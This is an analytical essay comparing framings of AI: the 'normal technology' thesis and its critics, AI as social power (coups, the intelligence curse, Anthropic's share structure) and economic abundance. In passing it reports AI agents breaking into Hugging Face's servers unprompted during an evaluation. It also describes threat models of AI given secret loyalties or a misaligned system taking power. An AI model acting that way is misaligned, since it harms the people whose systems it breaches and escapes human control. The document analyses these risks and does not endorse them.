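Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its effects into four stages. The table combines the history of electric power with examples from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | What happens | Electricity in factories | Language models | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods | Electromagnetism; alternating and direct current | The models themselves | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
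| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | Motors that a factory can buy | A code editor with AI built in | Products that usually work are often not reliable enough |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | An owner replaces the steam engine | Individuals make simple apps for themselves | Users need time to learn |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology | Owners redesign the factory | Software adapts closely to each user | Reorganisation is slow, and so is changing laws and norms |

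In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. Nobody had to shovel coal any more, but the electrical parts were hard to keep working and many owners stayed with steam, as Newport explains in *On the Dynamo and Email*, drawing on the economic historian Paul David. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, but this required managers who understood the possibilities and often new buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor put the delay at about 40 years. According to the IMF (2025), the historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam had also been slow, coming only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it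 were at first a small share of the economy.

Similar delays affect AI. At the invention stage, the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but researchers sidelined neural networks, the basis of all today's language models, for decades. At the innovation stage, a tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Learning can also depend on use. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads and each expansion had to be safe, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

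Adoption can be slow even when the product is one click away. O'Reilly reports, citing figures from OpenAI's chief executive, that almost a year after the company released models that "think" at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users chose them on a given day. The guide's example of slow diffusion is American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

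### The argument in premises

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for staying calm about the speed of AI research has three premises:

1. The benefits and harms of AI come from deploying it, and not from developing it.
2. Deployment is slow where errors are costly.
3. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so improving the system's design cannot remove them.

They conclude that individuals, companies and governments have many points at which to steer AI, and enough time to use them.

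The first premise seems close to a truism, since a model has no effect until someone runs it, and the guide calls the thesis almost tautological. But developers run their models long before they sell them. The agents that reached Hugging Face's servers did so during an evaluation, with no customer involved. If an evaluation counts as deployment, the premise still holds, but it no longer guarantees a long delay between building a system and feeling its effects.

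For the second premise, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a survey of about 50 ways organisations use software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems use simple statistical methods that are decades old. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that these organisations are the most cautious users and that the most aggressive users will determine the pace of adoption. A hospital holds months of meetings before it buys a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

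Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these totals do not show what people use AI for. Much of doctors' use is transcribing notes. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law and professional codes also discourage doctors from leaving the decision to AI. 76% and 12% are so far apart that the surveys probably measured different things. The second premise seems sound for decisions that an institution makes as a whole, but weaker for the people inside it, who can use AI without asking anyone. It does not apply to criminals, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything.

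The third premise matters most for superintelligence. A brilliant drug designer still needs clinical trials, and learning how people respond to a new economic policy requires trying it on people. The AI Futures Project objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving took decades because the programs needed far more examples than a human does, and that later programs may need fewer. This is a good reply to the claim that learning must be slow, but a weaker one to limits that other people impose, such as licensing. The project also expects a superintelligence to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, but this assumes the kind of system that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt anyone can build.

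### Why they reject "superintelligence"

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" because they deny that animals, people and future AI can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They also think that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for society, rather than intelligence. People have gained most of their power through tools, while their brains have changed little since the Stone Age. If AI is another tool, the right comparison is between AI alone and people who have AI.

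"AI as Normal Technology" also makes the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It argues that few real tasks are like chess, where enormous amounts of computation give machines a decisive advantage. It attributes much of the remaining error in forecasting to chance, which nobody can remove.

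The AI Futures Project responds by citing a 2017 parody paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. Size, like intelligence, has several dimensions, and it is unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet certainly is. The project also notes that statistical methods and better ways of combining opinions have raised the best human performance in forecasting several times since the 1980s, and it sees no reason why the present record should be the ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this misreads them, because they never tied human ability to biology. They agree that better polls and better training will reduce the error for both people and machines, and claim only that a trained team with fairly simple tools can get nearly all of the benefit.

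The critics seem to be right that a vague scale can have clear extremes. Comparing AI with people who have AI is a better idea, though it can hide a loss of control. If a person contributes only a signature, the team is as capable as the AI alone, and the person is not really in charge. The number of chess-like tasks may also be larger than it looked in 2025. By August 2026 the strongest models were producing original discoveries, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

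### Resilience or restriction

One response to dangerous AI is nonproliferation, or limiting who may build or release the most capable models. Kapoor and Narayanan argue against relying on it in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026). Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to guard, but AI has no equivalent. Competitors match the best models within months, and some publish theirs for anyone to download. To stop this, governments would need to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps control where researchers may go. A single cheaper training method could then defeat these controls, leaving a society that had depended on them unprepared.

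Kapoor and Narayanan would rather focus on resilience. For cybersecurity, this means using AI to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids, and paying people who report flaws. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials would help protect against engineered diseases, whether or not the attacker used AI. They cite the precedent of automated bug-finding software, which has long been far better than unaided humans at detecting certain flaws. It was free to everyone, including criminals, and became a standard defensive tool. They admit that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds taking major websites offline, and that the American government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience requires.

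They also have a political reason, which is that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. In his slides, Narayanan advises people to worry about unchecked capitalism instead. A legal scholar reviewing their work in Jotwell interprets them as also arguing that new laws against the catastrophic harms of advanced AI would be premature, because they would aim at the wrong targets if written now.

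Resilience works best against harms from which a society can recover, which by definition excludes an existential catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. The AI Futures Project finds the distinction between speculative and other risks unconvincing. Skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war have differed by a factor of ten, yet Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard that risk as speculative. In early 2020, many people also dismissed the risk of a coronavirus pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions.

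Thompson accepts the framing's economic claims but doubts its safety claims. The guide calls this position coherent because the arguments for the two barely overlap. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks is a reason to expect jobs to change gradually, but it gives little reason to think that a system already built and acting without authorization would be safe.

### Code written and code shipped

Programming is a hard test for the idea that AI's effects come slowly, because programmers adopted AI earlier than almost anyone. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with apparent non-users in the same week would have been less reliable, because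 many of the latter may have been using AI privately.

The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on a task. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40%. Adding the first kind of agent brought the increase to 140%, and adding the second brought it to 180%. With all three, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and worked on 50% more projects, but they published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

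Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links, the steps that AI has sped up much less. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide that it is ready. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At an elasticity of zero, the two would be like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless without right ones.

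A simplified version of their model shows how severe 0.25 is. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, with both starting at 1 and mattering equally:

Output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even infinite code raises it by only 26%, unless human effort also increases or AI starts doing the reviewing.

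The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but the total use that new apps get in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. Many of the new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find the good ones, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. But the study excludes software that companies write for their own use, where some of the largest gains may be, and it was finished in May 2026, before the strongest current models came out. The effect on releases has also grown with each generation of tools, from 10% for autocomplete alone to 30% for all three. The weak links are human tasks for now, but the study does not show that they must remain so.

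Large software rewrites are the best evidence on the other side. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's model, converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and estimated that the project would once have taken a team a year or two.

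Rewriting existing software suits AI unusually well. The old program shows what the new one should do, which makes mistakes easier to catch, and customers don't have to change how they work. Because errors were easy to find, the two cases fit the second premise fairly well. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that organisations are always slow, because a company that controls every stage from writing to release can evidently complete them all in a few months.

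Consumers have also taken up AI quickly. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a chatbot costs much less than a computer did and that most people used generative AI rarely. By one estimate, it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They say that "deployment is not diffusion," because hundreds of millions of people can get a new model on the day of its release without changing how they work. The AI Futures Project thinks hours are a poor measure, because Amazon has transformed shopping even though people spend only minutes a week on it.

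AI's modest economic effects so far are weak evidence about how important it will become. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that electricity also went decades without measurable productivity gains and still proved transformative. Someone who expects AI to be at least as important as electricity could therefore predict the same slow start.

### "Unless and until"

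In the July 2026 talk, Narayanan said that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause. This is more cautious than the 2025 guide, which applied the framework even to a world with self-improving AI, although according to a footnote the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong in that case. O'Reilly quotes an even firmer statement, that self-improvement would be no exception to the usual patterns of diffusion.

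Critics can reasonably call this a large concession. The AI Futures Project had described self-improvement as its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, and expected it to begin within two to ten years. If the framework holds only until self-improvement begins, the two sides are partly disagreeing about when that will happen.

Despite this concession, Narayanan argued in the same talk that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, since a company with a much better model would still have to get it into hospitals, courts and factories. This claim about jobs could be true even if self-improvement worked. It does not answer the fear of takeover, because an AI system seeking power would not first need hospitals to adopt it. The concession therefore leaves the economic argument mostly intact but weakens the safety argument considerably.

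The word "discontinuity" is also a problem, because neither side expects a sudden jump. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the automation of AI research will increase gradually. The AI Futures Project also expects continuous progress, but notes that something continuous can still be steep, like the face of Mount Everest. A company could move from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them with no clear day on which the exception took effect.

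In 2025 the guide said that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That is hard to maintain given METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, although people still chose the research goals and checked the results in August 2026, according to Axios. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early-warning system that would show when agents cross the thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields. The framework now seems to need something like this, since it holds only under a condition that somebody has to keep checking.

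### When AI can do the adopting

Much of the 40-year delay with electric motors was the time people needed to redesign factories. A sufficiently general AI could study a company, plan the new layout, retrain the staff and learn from its mistakes. If so, past delays may be a poor guide, because no earlier technology could fit itself into an organisation. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and that it is not obvious where they would go if machines took over mental work too.

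Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that many bottlenecks come from regulations or conflicting interests rather than a lack of skill, since earlier software has already captured many of the easy gains. In law, cheaper drafting may just lead both sides to file more documents. They also expect most future work to be specifying what AI should do and supervising it. This would change nearly everything people do at work, but the industrial revolution changed work about as much.

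Their favourite example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would surpass them within five years. Narayanan's slides show demand for radiologists growing for decades. Narayanan notes that this does not seem to be because radiologists do anything better than AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Thompson reports that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising.

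Radiology is a good reason to distrust forecasts that infer job losses directly from what AI can do. It is weaker evidence about AI that could run the whole department, which nobody has yet built. The reply about supervision also depends partly on what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. People will keep supervising AI if laws and employers require it, even when the supervisor does not improve the work. They think society should require it, but that does not show that it will, particularly if unsupervised competitors are cheaper.

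### Is acceptance already settled?

Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, objects to the framing from nearly the opposite direction. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a November talk, Watters (2026) holds that AI still does not work as advertised and that people who fear superintelligence vastly exaggerate it. The word "normal", Watters argues, places AI in a long line of inventions presented as progress, and so makes accepting it look like the natural course of events.

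Watters draws on *Forces of Production*, in which the historian David Noble studied how computers came to control American factory machines after the Second World War. Noble found that corporate and military interests shaped the technology. Engineers described themselves as serving progress in general, which protected their work from political scrutiny. Watters thinks that calling AI a normal technology can protect it in the same way, because once people regard it as normal, they argue about how to adapt to it and stop asking who chose it.

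Watters partly misreads Narayanan and Kapoor. Watters takes "normal" to mean mundane, which they have repeatedly denied. They also reject, as firmly as Watters does, the idea that technology determines its own future. They write in their guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have made the contrast with superintelligence clear. In July, Narayanan urged AI researchers to set clear boundaries on which parts of their own work AI should do, and warned of a political backlash if they simply gave in.

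Watters has a stronger case against the advice that comes with the framing. In his slides, Narayanan advises governments to promote diffusion and to invest in whatever makes automation more useful, such as training and energy supply. He warns against hasty adoption, but mostly treats the barriers to diffusion as problems to solve. A school board may be deciding whether to have AI in its classrooms at all. Watters considers refusal a legitimate choice, and would first ask who has the power to refuse.

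## AI as social power

The social-power framing treats AI as a means for some people to gain control over others. It starts from the question of who has the power to refuse, which Watters would put to a school board. Someone who holds this view can accept that hospitals and factories will adopt AI slowly, but will still want to know who decided to adopt it and who had to live with the decision.

Social power is power over other people. It differs from power in Turner's theorem, which is the ability to achieve many different goals. A castaway with plenty of food has some power in Turner's sense, but no social power, because nobody else is on the island. The most familiar form of social power is command. In the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A manager who uses software to set the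 pace of work in a warehouse has this kind of power. People also have power when they control something others need, such as the chips that a small AI company has to rent, or when they influence what others know and believe, as a chatbot's developer does when deciding how it answers questions about an election. Influence over belief is the hardest form to notice, because the people it affects may think they made up their own minds.

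### Three versions of the framing

In the most common version, AI extends the power that companies and states already have. Kate Crawford argues in *Atlas of AI* (2021) that AI systems mostly serve interests that are already dominant. She follows the industry to a lithium mine in Nevada, an Amazon warehouse and the low-paid workers who label training data. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson point out that British wages hardly rose in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution. Workers shared properly in the gains only later, when new kinds of job appeared and workers won unions and the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that people choose the direction of a technology, and that those with the power to choose tend to benefit. For example, a hospital could use the same AI model to help nurses diagnose patients or to monitor the nurses.

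Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans proposed a second version in *Science* in 2025. They call large models "cultural and social technologies" and compare them with markets and bureaucracies, which let people use knowledge that others have gathered. In an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek, a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers far away use less of it without knowing why. A tax office reduces millions of complicated lives to a few categories that it can act on. A language model condenses an enormous amount of writing and lets anyone query the result. Each of these summaries leaves things out, so whoever designs it has some power over what other people can know.

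This version explains effects that ownership doesn't. If millions of people learn about a dispute from the same few models, they may all miss the same facts, whoever owns the models. It is less convincing about agents. Farrell and colleagues argued against seeing large models as intelligent agents. But the strongest models can now finish a week's programming and make original discoveries, which are hard to describe as summaries of what people had already written.

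The third version is about AI that could replace people almost everywhere. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, warns that a small group could use such AI to seize control of a state. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a slower process in *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series from the same year. They expect AI to end the economy's need for ordinary people, which would remove powerful organisations' reason to look after them. The name comes from the "resource curse", in which a government funded by oil can neglect its schools without losing that revenue.

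### Ruling without people

Either danger could arise only if AI can do the work that rulers now need people for, including policing and administration. The AI must also obey whoever controls it, and only a few people must have that control. It must also be true that rulers shared power in the past largely because they needed other people's labour or loyalty.

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Officers must pass on orders, soldiers must obey them, and officials must keep the government running. Any of them can refuse, and each is more likely to refuse if they expect others to do the same. The Soviet hardliners who tried to take power in August 1991 had the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB on their side. They failed within three days, largely because their forces would not storm the Russian parliament building.

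Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. The systems might pass this loyalty on to the successors they help build, and it might stay hidden until those successors are running much of an army. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems so that they can check one another.

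The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) traces the intelligence curse to AI becoming the dominant factor of production, which means that output depends mainly on machines and their owners. Drago expects firms to stop hiring juniors first and then replace people level by level, because a firm that keeps its staff will have higher costs than one that doesn't. Governments would come to depend on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to pay for education or listen to voters. This is a form of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their institutions step by step, without anyone plotting it or any AI seizing power.

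AI is still far from meeting the first condition. Writing software is a small part of what a state needs done, and an army also needs machines that can move, guard and repair things. The coup argument also requires AI to be obedient, whereas people who fear an AI takeover worry that it will not do what its makers want. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* connects the two fears. Anyone who attempts a coup with AI must trust it with force and will have few people left to keep it in check, so a misaligned system could easily take power for itself. A ruler who replaced the army with AI would then depend on the AI instead. Better alignment would make the ruler safer from the AI, which would be bad for everyone else.

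### Did rulers share power because they needed people?

According to the notes to 80,000 Hours' podcast interview with Davidson, *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, industrial nations needed educated and empowered citizens to stay competitive, which allowed democracies to flourish for the first time, but advanced AI will probably reverse this.

Some of the history fits. Britain needed millions of soldiers and munitions workers in the First World War, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over 30. Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle".

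Rulers have often needed people and given them little in return. The Black Death made workers scarce across Europe. In England wages rose and serfdom declined, but in much of eastern Europe landlords responded to the shortage by tying peasants to the land. Slave owners in the American South also depended on the workers they coerced. The Soviet Union educated millions of engineers, raised enormous armies and remained a dictatorship. A ruler who needs people has a reason to coerce them as well as a reason to bargain with them, and the outcome depends largely on whether they can withhold what the ruler needs.

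People can also have political influence when no ruler needs them. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet parties compete hard for their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence for the resource curse is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such effect in a 2011 study that followed countries over much longer periods.

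The claim is therefore too strong as a general account of why people have rights. A weaker claim still holds, that people's ability to refuse to cooperate has protected rights they already had. In 1920 the German army declined to defend the elected government against the Kapp Putsch, but a general strike defeated the coup within days. Pensioners' votes matter because officials count them and because the police would not help a government that ignored the result. If AI systems did the jobs of the strikers, officials and police, that protection would depend on what those systems would refuse to do and who had decided that.

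This makes timing important. Drago expects the outcome to be fixed within one to five years after AI that outperforms people at most economic work becomes widely available. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes, among other remedies, bringing institutions closer to ordinary people as AI grows more powerful. Judging by the historical evidence, this would be much easier while those people can still go on strike.

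### Who can decide what at Anthropic

Company documents can partly show whether a few people control AI today. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company's initial public offering, describes five classes of shares with very different rights.

| Who holds the shares | Class | What the holders can decide | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, and the founders as ordinary investors | A | Up to 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
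| A company that the seven co-founders own | F (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | Who fills a majority of the seats on the board | No |
| Employees other than the founders | E | Certain limited matters | No |
| Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | N | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

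Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which means the seven founders together own roughly 9% of it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the vote.

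Four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. If no majority agrees, the vote follows the split among the public's Class A votes, so other shareholders decide. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The trust is the more unusual part. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The LessWrong user loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, notes that the agreement governing the trust is not public. In early October, before the offering, the trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors but had left one of those seats empty. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust would not have a majority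 until the seat was filled.

Suppose the board disagrees about releasing a profitable model that may be dangerous. Public shareholders who want the profits can complain or sell their shares. The founders can replace only the minority of directors whom the trust does not choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees authority over strategy and daily management, so they cannot order a delay themselves. But they can replace the directors they elected with others who will order one. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, presumably by this means. The trustees would first have to find out that there was a problem. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, run the company, sit on its board and belong to the founders' holding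 company, so they will usually know more than the people who are meant to check them.

The filing warns that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, but investors did not seem to mind. The day before pricing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it would sell 980 million at $83, for a total of about $81 billion. Founder control is also common. According to figures that Lichtenberg cites, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share.

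Formal rights do not always determine who wins a dispute. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts an example from OpenAI. The board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were leaving. The staff could overrule the board because OpenAI was worth much less without them. Staff at other AI companies could use the same power to restrain a chief executive, but they will lose it if AI does most of the research. Drago and Laine fear a similar loss of power across whole countries.

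### Why few companies can compete

Amazon and Google have no ordinary vote at Anthropic, but they supply it with money and computing capacity. An outsider can also seek influence by starting a rival company, but this has become extremely expensive. By July 2026, large technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). By the end of October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed over $3 trillion more to future spending, according to a Bloomberg tally (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of this and Meta for more than $800 billion.

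These totals overstate what the companies will soon spend on AI. About $1.3 trillion is for future leases, some of which last 30 years, and part of the rest is unrelated to data centres. A newcomer would still have to raise enormous sums before it had any customers. Computing capacity is a strain even for Anthropic, which has plenty of customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

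The barrier is lower for companies that don't need the best model because, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, the leaders' technical advantage does not last long. But running a model for hundreds of millions of users still takes data centres, so computing capacity is probably harder for a rival to match than technical knowledge.

Large commitments can also make a company vulnerable. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they take in, and a company that has promised to pay for decades of computing cannot easily slow down. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) warns that a downturn would also hurt people who own no AI shares, through their jobs and retirement savings. A few boards are therefore exposing many people to risks they never agreed to, regardless of who would own the gains if the investments succeed.

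### Does talk of superintelligence serve its makers?

Several critics apply the power analysis to the existential-risk framing. James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, calls talk of superintelligence an "apparatus of power" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). O'Sullivan repeats the complaint that such talk distracts from present harms, and also argues that it makes the people who build AI look like humanity's reluctant guardians. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, similarly holds that research institutes close to industry help it spread speculation about AI.

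*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that worrying about superintelligence costs a company nothing in the near term. If AI stays controllable, the company's profits are safe, and if it doesn't, everyone is dead and profits no longer matter. A company can therefore fund research on extinction and look responsible, while a serious effort to deal with discrimination or energy use would cost it money now.

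A claim can be true even if it benefits the person making it. Companies that sell smoke alarms benefit when people worry about fires, but fires are still a real danger. A speaker's interests are a good reason to give less weight to their word, but they do not affect an argument that others can check for themselves. The idea that AI could improve itself until it far surpassed people is also older than the AI industry. Grba traces it to the mathematician Jack Good, who proposed it in the 1960s, when no AI company existed to profit from it. AI companies also do not always gain from warnings about AI, since a company that wants to avoid regulation would benefit if politicians thought the danger was imaginary.

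Loi and colleagues' argument works well against companies that fund alignment research and otherwise carry on as before, but it is weak against people who want to stop the development of superintelligence, because a ban would cost the companies much of what they have invested. O'Sullivan's main American example, President Biden's 2023 executive order, has a similar problem. The order placed its strictest duties on the developers of the largest models, and it is hard to see how that favoured them unless the rules hurt smaller rivals more.

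The critics have a stronger argument about who should respond to the danger. Even if superintelligence is as dangerous as its makers fear, they may not be the right people to manage it. Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks are serious, and describe one that fits their own concerns, in which human rights abuses weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against threats to everyone. People who fear extinction have good reason to care about this risk too.

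### Conduct that nobody chose

The AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers without being told to, and it is hard to see which shareholder gained. Knowing who owns the developer does not explain why the agents did it. An investigator would have to study how they were trained and what task they were pursuing. An analyst who insists that everything AI does reflects somebody's interests will have to blame someone who wasn't responsible or ignore the incident. The philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton makes a broader criticism of the habit of treating AI as a mirror of society.

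The best answer is that people choose the conditions in which accidents happen. Before a chemical plant leaks, somebody has decided how much to spend on valves and whose homes will be next door. Similarly, somebody decided how securely to isolate the agents and how closely to watch them. Hugging Face had no part in those decisions but had to deal with the intruders. Farrell and colleagues' version can go a little further, because markets also produce unintended results, such as bank runs, and social scientists have long experience of explaining them.

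This answer is enough when a more careful or more accountable owner would have prevented the harm, but not when the harm comes from training methods that nobody yet knows how to make reliable. A publicly owned laboratory that used the same methods would probably produce agents that behaved much like Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

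## AI as economic abundance

Technology companies have committed trillions of dollars to data centres because they expect people to buy enormous amounts of work done by AI. The abundance framing focuses on what those buyers would gain. Its supporters expect that nearly everything will eventually cost a small fraction of what it does today.

Abundance here means a large fall in the cost of most goods and of intellectual work. Cost is best measured as the share of a person's income that something takes, since a lower price does not help someone whose income has fallen further. Abundance differs from growth, which is a rise in total output. A country can grow by working longer hours without anything becoming cheaper. Things can also become cheaper without much growth. A printed encyclopaedia once cost a family weeks of wages, while Wikipedia is free and so adds almost nothing to measured output.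 Abundance can coexist with inequality, because everyone might be able to afford a good lawyer in a society where a few families own most of the land. Some scarcity would also remain, since only a few houses can stand on the beach however cheap houses become.

### Pencils, geniuses and electricity

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) measured abundance by falling prices, because a price cut works like a pay rise for everyone who buys the product. He argued that if intelligence and energy became "too cheap to meter", all physical goods could become as cheap as pencils, which are themselves complicated to make. He also expected technology to keep raising wages, as it had for 300 years.

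In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks it might make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, mainly by speeding up the rare discoveries, such as gene editing, that make many others possible. He is less confident about economics. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in poor countries, which would raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per person from about $2,000 to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. Ten years of such growth would multiply income by six, which is about enough if the population stays constant, but five years would raise it to only about $5,000 per person.

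*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) describes how physical goods could also become abundant. People would build the first million humanoid robots conventionally, and those robots would then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots and data centres. As this happens, the cost of intelligence should approach the cost of electricity. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would cover about 30,000 queries, though a week-long programming job uses far more electricity than a query. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will get rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before.

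Both executives returned to the subject in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Altman talked in July about looking beyond superintelligence to whatever comes next, for the first time in more than a decade. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, describes Amodei's sequel as mostly about the dangers and how to minimise them without giving up the benefits.

The case needs four things to be true:

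1. AI can substitute for human labour, including the labour of researchers.
2. People can build the necessary capital, such as chips, power stations and robots, fast enough.
3. The gains reach most people.
4. People are better off for having them.

Andreessen treats the third as nearly automatic. Altman and Amodei do not, and both call for deliberate efforts to spread the benefits.

### How growth could become explosive

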